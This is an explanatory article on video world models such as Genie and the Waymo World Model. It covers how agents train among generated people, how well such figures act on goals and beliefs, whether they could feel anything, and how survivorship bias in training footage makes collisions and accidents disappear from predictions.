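# Simulated people in generated worlds and what agents learn from them about humans

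## How does an agent learn in a generated world?

A video world model is a neural network that generates a moving scene frame by frame and changes it in response to a user's actions. A person at a keyboard can walk through the scene much as they would walk through a video game, although no programmer has built the streets or written rules for the objects. An AI agent can do the same by receiving frames and sending back commands. Developers want these generated worlds largely because it is harder for agents to practice in the real one. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents have surpassed humans in games, mathematics and coding, where a failed attempt has minor consequences, but have stalled in robotics and laboratory science, where each attempt takes time, money or physical risk.

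Some of these worlds contain simulated people. They consist of predicted images and sounds, so there is no real person to hurt or delay. An agent could meet thousands of them before it meets a human being, and what it learns from them depends on how it is trained.

### The basic terms, in a station hall

A wheeled robot has to cross a crowded station hall to platform 4. Its *observations* are what its sensors deliver, in this case several camera frames a second. Its *actions* are the commands it can send to its wheels, such as forward, left, right and stop. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action based on the instruction and recent observations. The *reward* is the number that training teaches the robot to maximise over time; a designer might give 1 point for reaching the platform and subtract 0.02 for each second on the way. The *dynamics* are how the hall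 changes when the robot acts. As it drives forward, the floor slides past and the doorway grows larger in the camera view, and a woman with a suitcase steps aside or stays where she is.

The dynamics settle whether she steps aside, and the reward settles whether it makes any difference to the robot's training that she had to.

The real hall also holds facts that no camera shows: where the woman is going, whether she has noticed the robot, whether her knee hurts. Researchers call these the hidden state. In the standard formalism, which Yang sets out, the action moves the world from one state to the next, and the agent receives only an observation that the new state gives off. A video world model has no separate list of such facts. It learns to go from images to images, and its output is a probability distribution:

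p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

Here o is an observation, a is an action and t is the present moment. The model assigns a probability to each possible next frame, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. To run the world, the computer draws one frame from this distribution, shows it to the agent and adds it to the history, then repeats the step to generate a possible future. Developers fit the model by adjusting its weights until it assigns high probability to the frames that came next in recorded video.

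Nothing in the expression marks an outcome as good or bad. The suitcase toppling and the suitcase staying upright are two continuations, each with a probability. If toppling has a low probability, that comes from the footage, which may contain few such accidents, and not from the harm it would do. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) make the same point about Google DeepMind's world model of the same name, which, like any other environment, "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. Yang uses the term "world model" more broadly, to cover the dynamics, the reward and the range of realistic tasks. The narrower sense, the dynamics alone, suits Genie 3 better, since the model outputs frames and no score.

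### One turn of the training loop

Training in a generated world repeats four steps, many thousands of times.

1. The agent acts. The policy takes in the latest frames and the instruction ("go to platform 4") and puts out a probability for each action. The computer draws one of them, say "forward".
2. The world model predicts. It combines "forward" with the history and produces the next frames, in which the robot is half a metre further on and the crowd has shifted. These two steps alternate until the robot arrives or time runs out.
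3. A separate scorer assigns the reward. In an ordinary simulator a short program could read off the robot's exact position. A generated world offers only pictures, so the scorer has to work from the film of the attempt. Yang notes that roboticists often give this job to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and can rate whether the film shows the task done.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy. In the simplest version it makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more probable and the actions from worse ones less so, in proportion to the gap between each attempt's score and the average.

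As an invented example, suppose the robot makes two attempts under the reward given above. In the first, it waits for gaps in the crowd and arrives after 20 seconds, earning 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. In the second, it drives straight at people, the world model predicts that they move out of the way, and it arrives after 12 seconds, earning 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Measured against the average of 0.68, the first attempt counts as −0.08 and the second as +0.08, so the update makes driving at people slightly more likely.

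No component malfunctioned. People in stations do often step aside, and the scorer counted arrivals and seconds, as its designer intended. A world model that predicted the figure would stay in place could have reversed the ranking, and a penalty of more than 0.16 for driving at someone would have reversed it.

The robot has also learned about the hall only from the model's predictions, including their errors. Yang therefore proposes that agents periodically return to the real world for testing and new data, which developers would use to correct both the world model and the policy.

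### Genie 1 to Genie 4

DeepMind has produced four generations of a general-purpose world model called Genie. The first, from 2024, generated two-dimensional worlds. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), released that December, generates three-dimensional scenes from a single image and responds to keyboard and mouse. An encoder compresses each frame, a large network predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the latest action, and a decoder turns the prediction into a picture. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Users can also restart from the same frame and try other actions, which would let a robot meet the same crowd twice and behave differently. The team listed predicting other agents' behaviour among the abilities that emerged from training on video. In one of the outtakes it published,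 a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

Genie 3, announced in August 2025, ran in real time at 24 frames a second. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, its worlds remained largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute, and users could type in events such as a change of weather or a new character. They listed the agent's constrained range of direct actions as a limitation, and in their demonstrations it sent navigation commands. Such an agent can walk towards or around a figure, but it cannot do many of the things people do to and for one another. A prototype for exploring such worlds opened to Google's AI Ultra subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). In heise online's interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*, two members of the Genie team were thinking mainly of robotics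 and simulated disasters, which suggests that games were never the main purpose.

Genie 4 followed on October 27, 2026. It generates sound along with images, and its characters can speak with the user and each other. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says that Gemini, Google's family of language models, interprets the user's prompts and plans events while the world is running. Infobae's *Google presentó Genie 4, una IA que crea mundos con sonido* (2026) adds that a model called Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the scene, splits a goal into steps and checks the frames to see whether each step has happened. Events in a Genie 4 world can therefore follow a written plan as well as patterns learned from video. But the plan concerns what should appear on screen, and neither account describes Gemini scoring the conduct of an agent inside the scene.

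Google DeepMind lists several of the system's limits. Visual details and objects can drift over a session, real places are reproduced imperfectly, text is often legible only if the user supplies it, and the audio needs to be more accurate. The limit most relevant to a station hall is that modelling complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment remains a research problem. The Genie 3 announcement contained almost the same sentence nearly fifteen months earlier. By the developer's account, the figures now have voices and move more naturally, but their interactions with one another and with the user are still unreliable.

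The published figures for duration, the remaining entry, differ. DeepMind's page gives "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. The Indian Express reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, and Infobae attributes the same figure to TechCrunch and The Verge. The first figure probably measures how long a session can run, and the second how long the scene stays consistent. Either is long enough for a 20-second walk to the platform, but a passer-by who leaves the picture for three minutes may come back as someone else or not at all.

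### Who trains in generated worlds today

A generated world can be used to train or test an agent, depending on whether developers carry out the fourth step of the loop, updating the policy. If they let the agent act, watch the predicted frames and perhaps score the attempt, but leave the policy unchanged, they have only tested it. An agent can learn from generated people only if its policy is updated. DeepMind's published work with Genie includes several tests and, so far, one clear case of training.

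These experiments tested SIMA, an agent that had learned elsewhere. It follows instructions in three-dimensional worlds using a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder and colleagues placed an early version in a Genie 2 scene and told it to open a red door or a blue one. The Genie 3 developers gave a later version a set of goals to reach on foot.

The same holds for the main version of SIMA 2, which was trained without Genie 3. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started with a small Gemini model and trained it on recordings of people playing games, some with written reasoning and dialogue added. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method of the loop above, in research environments and commercial games. Afterwards, they used Genie 3 to generate photorealistic towns and landscapes, and found that the agent could walk to points of interest in them. This evaluation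 was qualitative, with example runs but no success rate.

SIMA 2 learned how to act mostly from the games. Two sizes of unmodified Gemini model completed only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the programmatic tasks in the training environments. Any habits SIMA 2 has in treating human figures may also come from the games, and combat is one of the eight skill categories in which the team measured it.

The same report's section on self-improvement describes a clear case of training. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The SIMA Team tried this first in ASKA, a Viking survival game excluded from the earlier training, and then in Genie 3, where the agent practised in urban worlds and was tested in natural ones. In the Genie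 3 experiment, neural networks supplied the tasks, the world, the actions and the score.

The team calibrated the scoring instructions against human preferences between pairs of attempts, and names two of the qualities that count: completing the task and "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions. A detour around a pedestrian could count as unnecessary, depending on how the scoring model interprets the film.

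Self-driving cars are the closest to a practical application. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, has adapted Genie 3 into the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Its engineers can control a simulation through driving commands, written prompts or the layout of the scene. The layout controls include where other road users are and how they behave, so an engineer may have set a generated pedestrian's path, with the model filling in the rest.

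The driving commands allow what-if replays of recorded trips. Waymo's example is whether its software could safely have driven "more confidently instead of yielding". For a crossing with pedestrians, the answer would be only as accurate as the model's prediction of what people do when a car doesn't yield.

It is less clear whether the software learns from these simulations or is only tested in them. Waymo writes that they "prepare" the software for rare situations and provide a more rigorous safety benchmark. The benchmark is a form of testing, but preparation could mean either. Bloomberg Government's press summary *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) states that the company trains its technology on the generated worlds, but Waymo's own announcement describes neither a reward nor an update to the policy.

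Google DeepMind's list of future applications for Genie 4 includes worlds in which agents such as SIMA learn new skills. DeepMind has already run an experiment with its robotics group in which Gemini 4 Argon, a large language model, wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed the steps as captions to Genie 4, which rendered them. The rendering previews the plan, but DeepMind does not describe any robot policy learning from it.

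How often an agent meets a person in these worlds is unknown. Neither DeepMind's Genie pages nor Waymo's announcement gives a figure. Their sample scenes are a poor guide because companies pick them for display, and the mix that an agent trains on could be quite different. Waymo illustrates extreme weather, rare events and unusual objects with fourteen captioned scenes, and one caption mentions a pedestrian, who is dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. The sample prompts for Genie 4 range from an empty rowboat on a lily pond to a rural Japanese station in the 1980s with a dense crowd along the whole platform.

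## What is a generated person?

A generated person is a human figure that exists only in a world model's predictions. For example, a world model might generate a station platform where a woman hurries with her suitcase towards a waiting train. The model computes each frame of the scene as a whole, and she is the part that looks like a hurrying woman, just as another part looks like a clock. No program stores a separate record of her name, speed and destination.

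In the training footage, people who lean forward, walk fast and look at a train usually reach its door a few seconds later, so the model gives a high probability to frames that bring a woman moving this way closer to the door. To predict this well, the model may need some internal state that stands for "heading for the train". Training scores only the predicted frames, so it neither requires such a state nor rules it out. Current video models lack explicit mechanisms for the intentions of the people they depict, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, but an implicit one could still form.

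### How a destination emerges

A real passenger has usually made up her mind before the camera sees her. Write *g* for her goal, such as boarding the train or leaving by the exit beyond it, and *h* for everything the frames have shown so far, along with the robot's actions. A perfect predictor would then satisfy

p(next frame | h) = Σ_g p(g | h) × p(next frame | g, h)

In words, it weights each possible goal by how likely that goal is given the film, and mixes the predictions that go with each.

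Suppose that, among women in the footage who walk like this, 70 in 100 board the train and 30 walk on to the exit. The generated woman starts with the same split. The computer samples a frame in which her shoulders turn slightly towards the door. That frame is added to the history, and the split shifts to perhaps 90 to 10. A few frames later she boards. If the user restarts the world from the first frame, she may walk to the exit instead. A real woman's destination is part of the station's hidden state, whereas the generated woman has only a spread of possible destinations, which the sampled frames gradually narrow.

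The difference may not be visible in the films, because by the rules of probability, a perfect predictor drawing one frame after another produces the same range of films as giving each woman a goal at the start and letting her pursue it. Real models produce a different range because their probabilities contain errors and their memory is limited. For example, a woman running for a train may drift away from it once the frames in which she turned to the door have dropped out of Genie 3's one-minute memory. Errors can also affect how her body moves. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* mentions people in Genie 3 who appear to walk backward.

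### Out of the frame, blocked or asked a question

If the robot turns its camera away from the woman for ten seconds and then back, what it sees depends on how the world model is built. *LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. In one, the computer keeps a state of the whole world, updates it at every step and then draws whatever the camera would see. In the other, which existing video world models follow, the network has only the past frames and the user's controls. While the woman is outside the camera's view, she appears in none of the new frames, so no time passes for her. The paper gives the example of a dog that is in mid-bite when the observer leaves and still in mid-bite when the observer returns.

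*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests video models on 225 tasks in which a process starts, disappears from view and comes back. The processes range from pouring water to the expected behaviour of a person or an animal. Among videos in which the process started and went out of view, Genie 3 continued it during the absence in 2.9 per cent and got the whole sequence right in none. The other three camera-controlled models did no better than 3.4 per cent. Ordinary video generators did somewhat better when a curtain or a switched-off light hid the scene. Two of them, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, averaged 84.6 per cent with a clear view and 17.4 per cent with a blocked one, so they can depict these processes but mostly fail to continue them unseen. The scores pool all six categories of task, so the rates for people alone may be higher or lower.

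A generated person also has to remain the same person when the camera returns to them. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) devotes 60 of its 260 cases to human figures and compares each figure's face and clothing with the first view every time the camera returns. Across the benchmark, memory got worse with repeated returns. A system can apparently score well on remembering people by keeping them still. Of the nine models tested, HY-WorldPlay was best at preserving people, objects and places, yet it started only 31.7 per cent of the events its prompts called for. Ma and colleagues had found no off-screen progress at all in a model of the same name.

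*World Observer* (2026) identifies a weakness in many of these tests. A vision-language model judges whether the reappearance looks natural, but it cannot check where the unseen object really went. An ordinary video world model keeps no record of the movements of a woman it generates, so there is nothing to check her reappearance against.

Duan and colleagues propose a remedy. When a person or animal enters the scene, their system leaves a virtual camera, called a monitor, at that spot and keeps generating video there after the observer turns away. A text prompt describes what the figure is likely to do next, and serves as something like the woman's stored intention. The system also limits the number of monitors and discards the one farthest from the observer, so a passenger who is far enough away freezes again.

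Suppose the robot stops between the woman and the train door. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest measurement of whether she would walk around it. It turns classic psychology experiments into prompts for video generators. One of them, detour reaching, derives from research on how infants get around a barrier to something they want. Eight models scored between 17.1 and 68.6 per cent on it, with Sora 2 Pro at the top. Each score averages five yes-or-no judgements, including fidelity to the prompt and visual stability, so it is not the percentage of figures that found a way round. The prompt also included the obstacle. A robot that drives into someone's path halfway through is harder, because the model has to revise a movement already under way.

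Answering a question is even harder, because the content of the reply has to come from somewhere. *HelloWorld* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model in which the user presses a button to make a character turn, wave or speak a short greeting. The user also supplies the content of the response by describing it in the prompt in advance, and the system lets that part of the prompt influence only the frames just after the button press.

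Ouyang and colleagues compared their model, HelloWorld, with five other world models on 400 samples. Where a character responded at all, HelloWorld placed the response in the correct third of the clip 81.7 per cent of the time. The others scored between 30.9 and 41.2 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. All six models had difficulty generating the right response. A judge choosing among eight descriptions recognised the requested action in 41.4 per cent of HelloWorld's clips and 50.5 per cent of those from the best rival, LingBot-World. Two models that tended to generate static scenes scored 10.5 and 8.0 per cent, below chance. The study predates Genie 4, whose characters can speak with the user, so it did not test how well their answers fit the situation.

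### Five kinds of simulated person

Engineers put simulated people in simulators long before video models could generate them, and most of what researchers know about agents among simulated people comes from these older kinds. The simplest is a replayed recording, in which the simulator moves a pedestrian along a path that a real person took for a real reason. But the replayed pedestrian cannot respond to a robot that wasn't there during the recording, so if the robot is in her way, she walks into it or through it.

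Rule-based pedestrians do respond. In *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (1995), Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár treat a walker almost as a particle under several forces. In simplified form, her acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + (repulsion from other people and walls)

where v is her present velocity, v₀ the speed she wants, e the direction of her destination and τ the time she takes to correct her course. Her destination is a term in the formula. A programmer can read it, change it, or add the robot to the list of things that repel her.

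A learned traffic or crowd model replaces the formula with a neural network trained on recorded tracks. It predicts people's positions, not their appearance, and it responds to a robot to the extent that the tracks contain similar encounters. Related models cover conversation at close range. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 4,000 hours of interaction between two people, which Meta used to train models that generate a character's face and body movements in response to a user's voice and image.

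Characters voiced by language models have the goals that are easiest to read. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave 25 characters in a small virtual town a written record of their experiences, which a language model used to plan their days. Zhang and colleagues consider such systems good at dialogue but weak at turning social predictions into physical action. For example, a character may say that she is late for her train but rely on a game engine to move her to the station.

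| Kind | What drives the figure | Where a goal would be found | Reaction to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | The recorded path of a real person | In the real person, on the day | None |
| Rule-based pedestrian | A formula or script | In a stored destination | Whatever the rules provide for |
| Learned traffic or crowd model | A network that predicts positions from recorded tracks | In an input, or implicit in the network | Depends on similar encounters in the recordings |
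| Character voiced by a language model | Generated text, often with a written memory | In a written plan | Flexible in words; movement depends on the engine |
| Generated person | Prediction of the next images and sounds | Implicit in the network, if anywhere | Possible but unreliable |

Designers can combine generated images with behaviour that is controlled separately. In Waymo's simulator, an engineer can set a road user's behaviour while the world model generates the images. TechTalks suggests using a separate agent system to control other characters and a physics engine to handle the bodies. These hybrids look like generated people on the screen, but an engineer can inspect and change their goals. When a figure is entirely generated, its behaviour in the frames is the only evidence of its goals, unless someone finds a way to read the network's internal state.

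### How well do the models predict what people do?

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Animate Agent World Modeling Benchmark*, isolated the problem of goals by giving models only positions and rotations instead of pictures. They recorded more than 45,000 trials in which robot avatars fetched objects, chased one another or copied one another's movements. In the central test, a model receives a trial up to the instant when an avatar picks up an object and has to simulate the rest. The avatar always takes the object to the same place in this kind of trial, so the outcome is certain.

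None of the ordinary models got more than half of these trials right, and two succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent. Their results improved sharply when they received five more time steps, which showed the avatar already moving towards its goal. Without those steps, they often continued the avatar's previous movement or left it standing. A version given the true final state did far better, which suggests that the other models could have simulated much of the journey if they had inferred the destination. These were small networks predicting robots, so the results provide little evidence about a video model of 2026. The distinction between continuing a movement and anticipating a goal is still useful, because people in a station often stop, look at a departure board and turn round.

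Video generators have since become good at many short social scenes. Peng and colleagues tested them with 135 prompts, nine for each of 15 psychology tasks, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the clips. Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6 per cent overall, Veo 3.1 scored 72.4, and the weakest model, LTX-1.0, scored 27.6. Both Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 scored 100 per cent on showing concern for someone in distress, but only 65.0 and 45.0 per cent on personal space, which is closer to what a robot would need from a generated crowd.

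The totals look better than they should for this purpose, for two reasons. Ten human raters watched 160 of the clips and were stricter than the automatic judge about whether the clips showed the intended social logic. Peng and colleagues also put 15 further experiments in an appendix, including ones on false beliefs and on how pedestrians avoid colliding, because they take longer than a clip of five to ten seconds.

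*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether generated people act on their beliefs. It paired each of 372 images with two prompts that describe what a person believes, wants or has noticed, but never what the person does. For example, a man might believe that an object is in a box that is actually empty. The video should show him opening the box, and if the prompt changes his belief, his action should change too. Eleven models made videos from the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the action fitted the person's state of mind. On a sample of 100 videos, it agreed with the majority of ten human experts 92 per cent of the time.

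Veo 3.1 produced the correct action in 59.5 per cent of cases and LTX 2.3 in 11.9 per cent, and nine of the eleven models scored below 40 per cent. Visual quality did not predict accuracy. HunyuanVideo 1.5 tied for the highest visual quality rating, 4.4 out of 5, but got only 23.0 per cent of the actions right. Some failed videos showed neither of the two expected actions, so a low score partly reflects figures who did nothing relevant rather than acting on the wrong belief.

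The results for pairs of prompts need more caution. Li and colleagues report that Wan 2.6 showed the right action for 39.0 per cent of individual prompts, but for both prompts in 51.1 per cent of pairs. These figures cannot both describe the full set, because every successful pair contains two successful prompts. The pair results may come from a subset.

Li and colleagues call the most characteristic error "Omniscient Bias", in which a generated person acts on what is true in the scene rather than on what they believe. In the station, a woman who doesn't know her platform has changed would walk to the new one anyway. A woman with her back to the robot might step aside as if she had seen it coming. If that happened often, a robot could learn that people notice it from every direction. This last point is an inference, because neither Li and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested a world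 in which an agent's actions change what people should do next.

### Is anybody there?

The ordinary view is that a generated person feels nothing because there is nobody to do the feeling. One reason for this view is that a generated person has no body. The woman on the platform has no heart rate to keep steady and no tissue to damage, and the computation runs equally well whether the frames show her healthy or ill. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on our being living organisms, which must constantly maintain themselves. If he is right, improving the predicted images would not bring her any closer to feeling.

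She also has no lasting needs. If she misses the train, nothing in the system is worse off, and she keeps hurrying only as long as frames that show her hurrying remain likely.

It is also unclear what would make the generated woman one continuing person. When the robot looks away, an ordinary video world model stops computing her, and when it looks back, the figure may have a different face. A person in dreamless sleep also has gaps in her experience, but the same brain keeps working throughout. The generated woman has no equivalent of that brain, only a network that also generates the clock and everyone else on the platform.

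We can tell little from her appearance about whether she feels anything. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that a system trained on human data can reproduce the signs of feeling without the feeling, which makes those signs poor evidence. We would expect a model trained on images of many worried passengers to generate a worried look on her face.

The strongest doubt is that a model that predicts people very well may do so by representing what they want and how they feel. Language models offer some evidence that this can happen. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang found that they could read the beliefs of characters in a story from a language model's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's performance on questions about beliefs changed markedly. The same may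 not be true of video models, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that any such representation is patchy, though a model can contain information that it fails to use.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023) that training a model to predict sets a target but leaves open which processes will reach it, much as natural selection for fitness led to seeing and flying. So even if a model only predicts frames, we can't conclude that nothing else happens inside it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom raises a more extreme worry, that a machine trying to understand human minds might simulate them in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, and then delete millions of them.

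The difference between representing a feeling and having one separates these positions. A novelist represents a character's grief without grieving, and, as John Searle observed in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A world model could contain a pattern of activity that represents anxiety and whose only effect is to make quick glances and short steps more likely in the next frame. For philosophers who define mental states by what they do, this pattern has very little of anxiety's role, because anxiety also takes over a person's attention, affects what she remembers, and gives her reasons to act differently next week.

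Searle's comparison does not settle every case. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious because consciousness depends on the brain's organisation, which the simulation preserves. But a video world model is trained to reproduce how people look and sound, not how their brains are organised, and many different inner processes could produce the same footage.

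Even if something in the network did have experiences, they might not be the woman's. They could belong to the whole network, with the woman as something it depicts. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), distinguish a language model from the characters it plays, and the same distinction applies to a network that generates forty passengers at once.

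For the systems tested so far, the case that generated people feel nothing is much stronger than the case that they feel something. It rests partly on how these systems are built, so it could weaken if they were built differently. At least two of the reasons given here would not apply to a figure whose internal state persisted off screen, whose needs carried over between encounters, and who learned from what happened to her. Duan and colleagues' monitors provide a limited form of off-screen persistence. Seth's objection would still apply to a figure with all three features.

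## What happens when a generated person would be hurt?

The station robot's training can penalise a collision only if the world model shows one. Suppose the robot drives at the woman with the suitcase while she is looking at the departure board. In the real hall, it would knock her down. If the model instead predicts that she drifts out of the way, the robot gets the reward for a quick trip, and nothing in its training reveals the mistake.

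Current models often predict a harmless outcome when the real one would be harmful. Researchers call this optimism bias and have found it in tests on road accidents, hazards in homes and workplaces, and robots that drop things. Hardly any of these tests involved harm to a person, so applying their results to the woman in the hall is largely an inference.

### Why recordings end safely

The best-supported explanation comes from research on driving. The people who record driving footage for research are careful drivers, and they brake or swerve when a situation becomes dangerous. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that collisions are therefore rare in the data, and that the dangerous encounters that do appear almost always end safely. The preprint calls this survivorship bias because a model trained on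 such footage learns what follows danger almost entirely from encounters that everyone survived.

The distortion can be large. Suppose pedestrians step in front of a car 1,000 times, and the car would hit 200 of them if it kept going. Safety drivers brake in 198 of those 200 cases, so the dataset contains only 2 collisions, along with the 800 encounters in which the car kept going and the pedestrian got clear. Among the recordings in which the car kept going, the collision rate is 2 in 802, or about 0.25 per cent, whereas the true rate is 20 per cent. Ten times as much footage from the same drivers would not reduce the error.

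In the recordings, a car very close to a pedestrian is also usually slowing down, so a model can learn to predict that the car will slow down in such scenes even when the command is to drive on.

### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin researchers tested for this bias with 100 real accidents from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos. They started predictions at four points in each video, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the collision. The model received a single frame and the path that the camera car actually took, but nothing about how anyone else would move. People watched the generated clips without knowing which model had made them and marked whether a collision occurred. Since all 100 recordings ended in a collision, a good model should have predicted collisions more often as the starting point moved closer to the impact.

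Two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, improved only slightly. Half a second before the collision, Vista predicted it in 9 per cent of the scenes and GEM in 12 per cent. By then there is little time for anyone to escape, so ordinary uncertainty about the future cannot explain the result. Vista may have been at some disadvantage because it received only a single frame. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working from three opening frames, which would indicate how things are moving. But the researchers' own model, described below, also received one frame and did far better.

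The collisions most often disappeared because the camera car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping in time. Also commonly, the two vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two patterns account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In other clips, the other road user changed course or vanished. When a van crossed in front of the camera car, the van faded away in Vista's clip, while the camera car stopped in GEM's.

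Each pattern would teach the station robot something false. If it commands "forward" and the film shows it stopping just short of the woman, the update credits "forward" with a stop that the robot never made. If she vanishes, the robot learns that the space she occupied was free.

The preprint does not break the 100 accidents down by who was hit. Both of the examples it illustrates are collisions between vehicles.

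### A dummy that keeps its distance

The same researchers also tested the models on something closer to a person, a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In February and March 2026, they pulled the dummy across the path of a research van on a closed route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. A human drove the van at low speed and braked for the dummy. The six trials differed in the dummy's clothing and the weather, and in three of them the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle.

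The researchers took frames from these recordings and had the models predict what would follow if the van kept going. In the published example from Vista, the van drives on but never reaches the dummy, which stays roughly the same distance ahead. When a scoring rule used Vista's predicted videos to choose between driving on and braking for a dummy that had begun to cross, it chose braking in only 30 per cent of the frames.

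This finding is about a dummy that slides across the road without moving its legs and cannot look up or jump back. The researchers also masked out test team members visible in the frames so they would not affect the predictions. A real pedestrian might more closely resemble the people in street footage used to train a model, but that footage would also include many pedestrians who got out of the way.

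### A model that has seen accidents

The proposed remedy is a *neutral world model*, trained on both accidents and ordinary driving. Its training set combines 7,700 routine clips from nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, with 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 uneventful clips from MM-AU. After the researchers repeated some clips to balance turns against straight driving, crashes made up 41 per cent of the samples.

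They also changed how training counts errors. An ordinary video model learns by reducing the average error over the whole image. A pedestrian who fills one per cent of the picture then has little influence on the result, and the model can do well by getting the road and the sky right. The neutral model uses a weighted error, which in simplified form is

error = Σ (1 + b) × (predicted − actual)²

The sum runs over all positions in the compressed video. The extra weight b is positive at positions linked to surrounding road users and close to zero elsewhere. The background still counts, but mistakes about people and vehicles now count more.

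Half a second before impact, the neutral model predicted the collision in 86 per cent of the scenes. It could have done this by predicting crashes everywhere, so the researchers also tested all three models on uneventful clips. In 50 such clips from MM-AU, the neutral model predicted four collisions (8 per cent), and the other two models predicted one each (2 per cent). In 100 nuScenes clips, no model predicted more than one. So the neutral model responds to events in the scene, not just to the look of dashcam footage. It also chose to brake in every frame in which the dummy had begun to cross.

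A false collision rate of 8 per cent could still matter in a crowded station. If that rate applied to each encounter, a robot that would safely pass a hundred people in reality would hit eight of them in the generated world. It might learn to stop whenever someone came near.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the accident footage and how much from the extra weight. The researchers trained a version without the extra weight, but compared the two only on how well generated road users follow a path set in advance. The extra weight helped with this, more for pedestrians than for vehicles. On paths designed to cause or avoid a conflict, generated pedestrians moved sideways about 84 per cent as far as instructed, and vehicles about 96 per cent. Path-following is the only measurement in the preprint reported separately for generated pedestrians, and it doesn't cover what happens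 to their bodies.

The remedy also requires footage of accidents. Dashcams have recorded thousands of road accidents, but there is probably no comparable archive of robots running into people in stations. And the model takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame clip, which is far too slow for an interactive world like Genie.

### Hot oil and live wires

Survivorship bias could affect any activity in which people usually prevent accidents. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for missing consequences in homes, laboratories and factories. They used accident reports and safety guidance to write 909 cases in which a robot does something dangerous. In one, the robot tips frozen, battered shrimp into an uncovered pot of oil at about 175 °C. The frost turns to steam at once, and the oil splashes violently and may catch fire.

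In each case, the video model gets a picture of the starting scene and an instruction listing the robot's actions, neither of which reveals the accident. Lai and colleagues collected eight videos per case from each of six systems. Human judges then checked whether the starting conditions were preserved, whether the robot carried out the dangerous action, and whether the documented accident followed with about the right severity. They kept the best of the eight videos.

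Google's Veo 3.1 got the scene, the robot's action and the resulting accident right in 121 of the 909 cases, or 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's Sora 2 did so in 67, or 7.4 per cent, and the other four systems never did. Some failures occurred before the accident was due, because the scene changed or the robot didn't do what it was told. Veo 3.1 got the scene and the action right in 515 cases, and showed the accident properly in 23.5 per cent of those. That figure fell to 14.7 per cent when Lai and colleagues counted all eight videos for each case instead of the best one.

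The other 76.5 per cent of the 515 cases contain two sorts of error. In about 30 per cent of all cases, Veo 3.1 received no credit for the outcome. In about another 46 per cent, it showed only part of the accident or got its severity wrong, for example by showing a little smoke instead of a fire. Either error could mislead a learner. If every fall in the station ended with the woman getting up and walking on, the robot would learn that knocking people over does little harm.

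These percentages should be read with caution because the same action does not cause the documented accident every time. Frozen shrimp can go into hot oil without starting a fire, so even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent. Lai and colleagues therefore had two people rewatch all the videos that had the right scene and action but had received no credit for the outcome. Of these 1,385 videos, 117 showed another plausible accident, and the other 1,268 continued as if nothing dangerous had happened.

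Video length may also have mattered. The two systems that sometimes succeeded made eight-second clips, while the four that never did made clips of about five seconds. Most of the accidents should begin within three seconds of the dangerous action, but if the robot acts late in a short clip, the clip may end before the accident begins.

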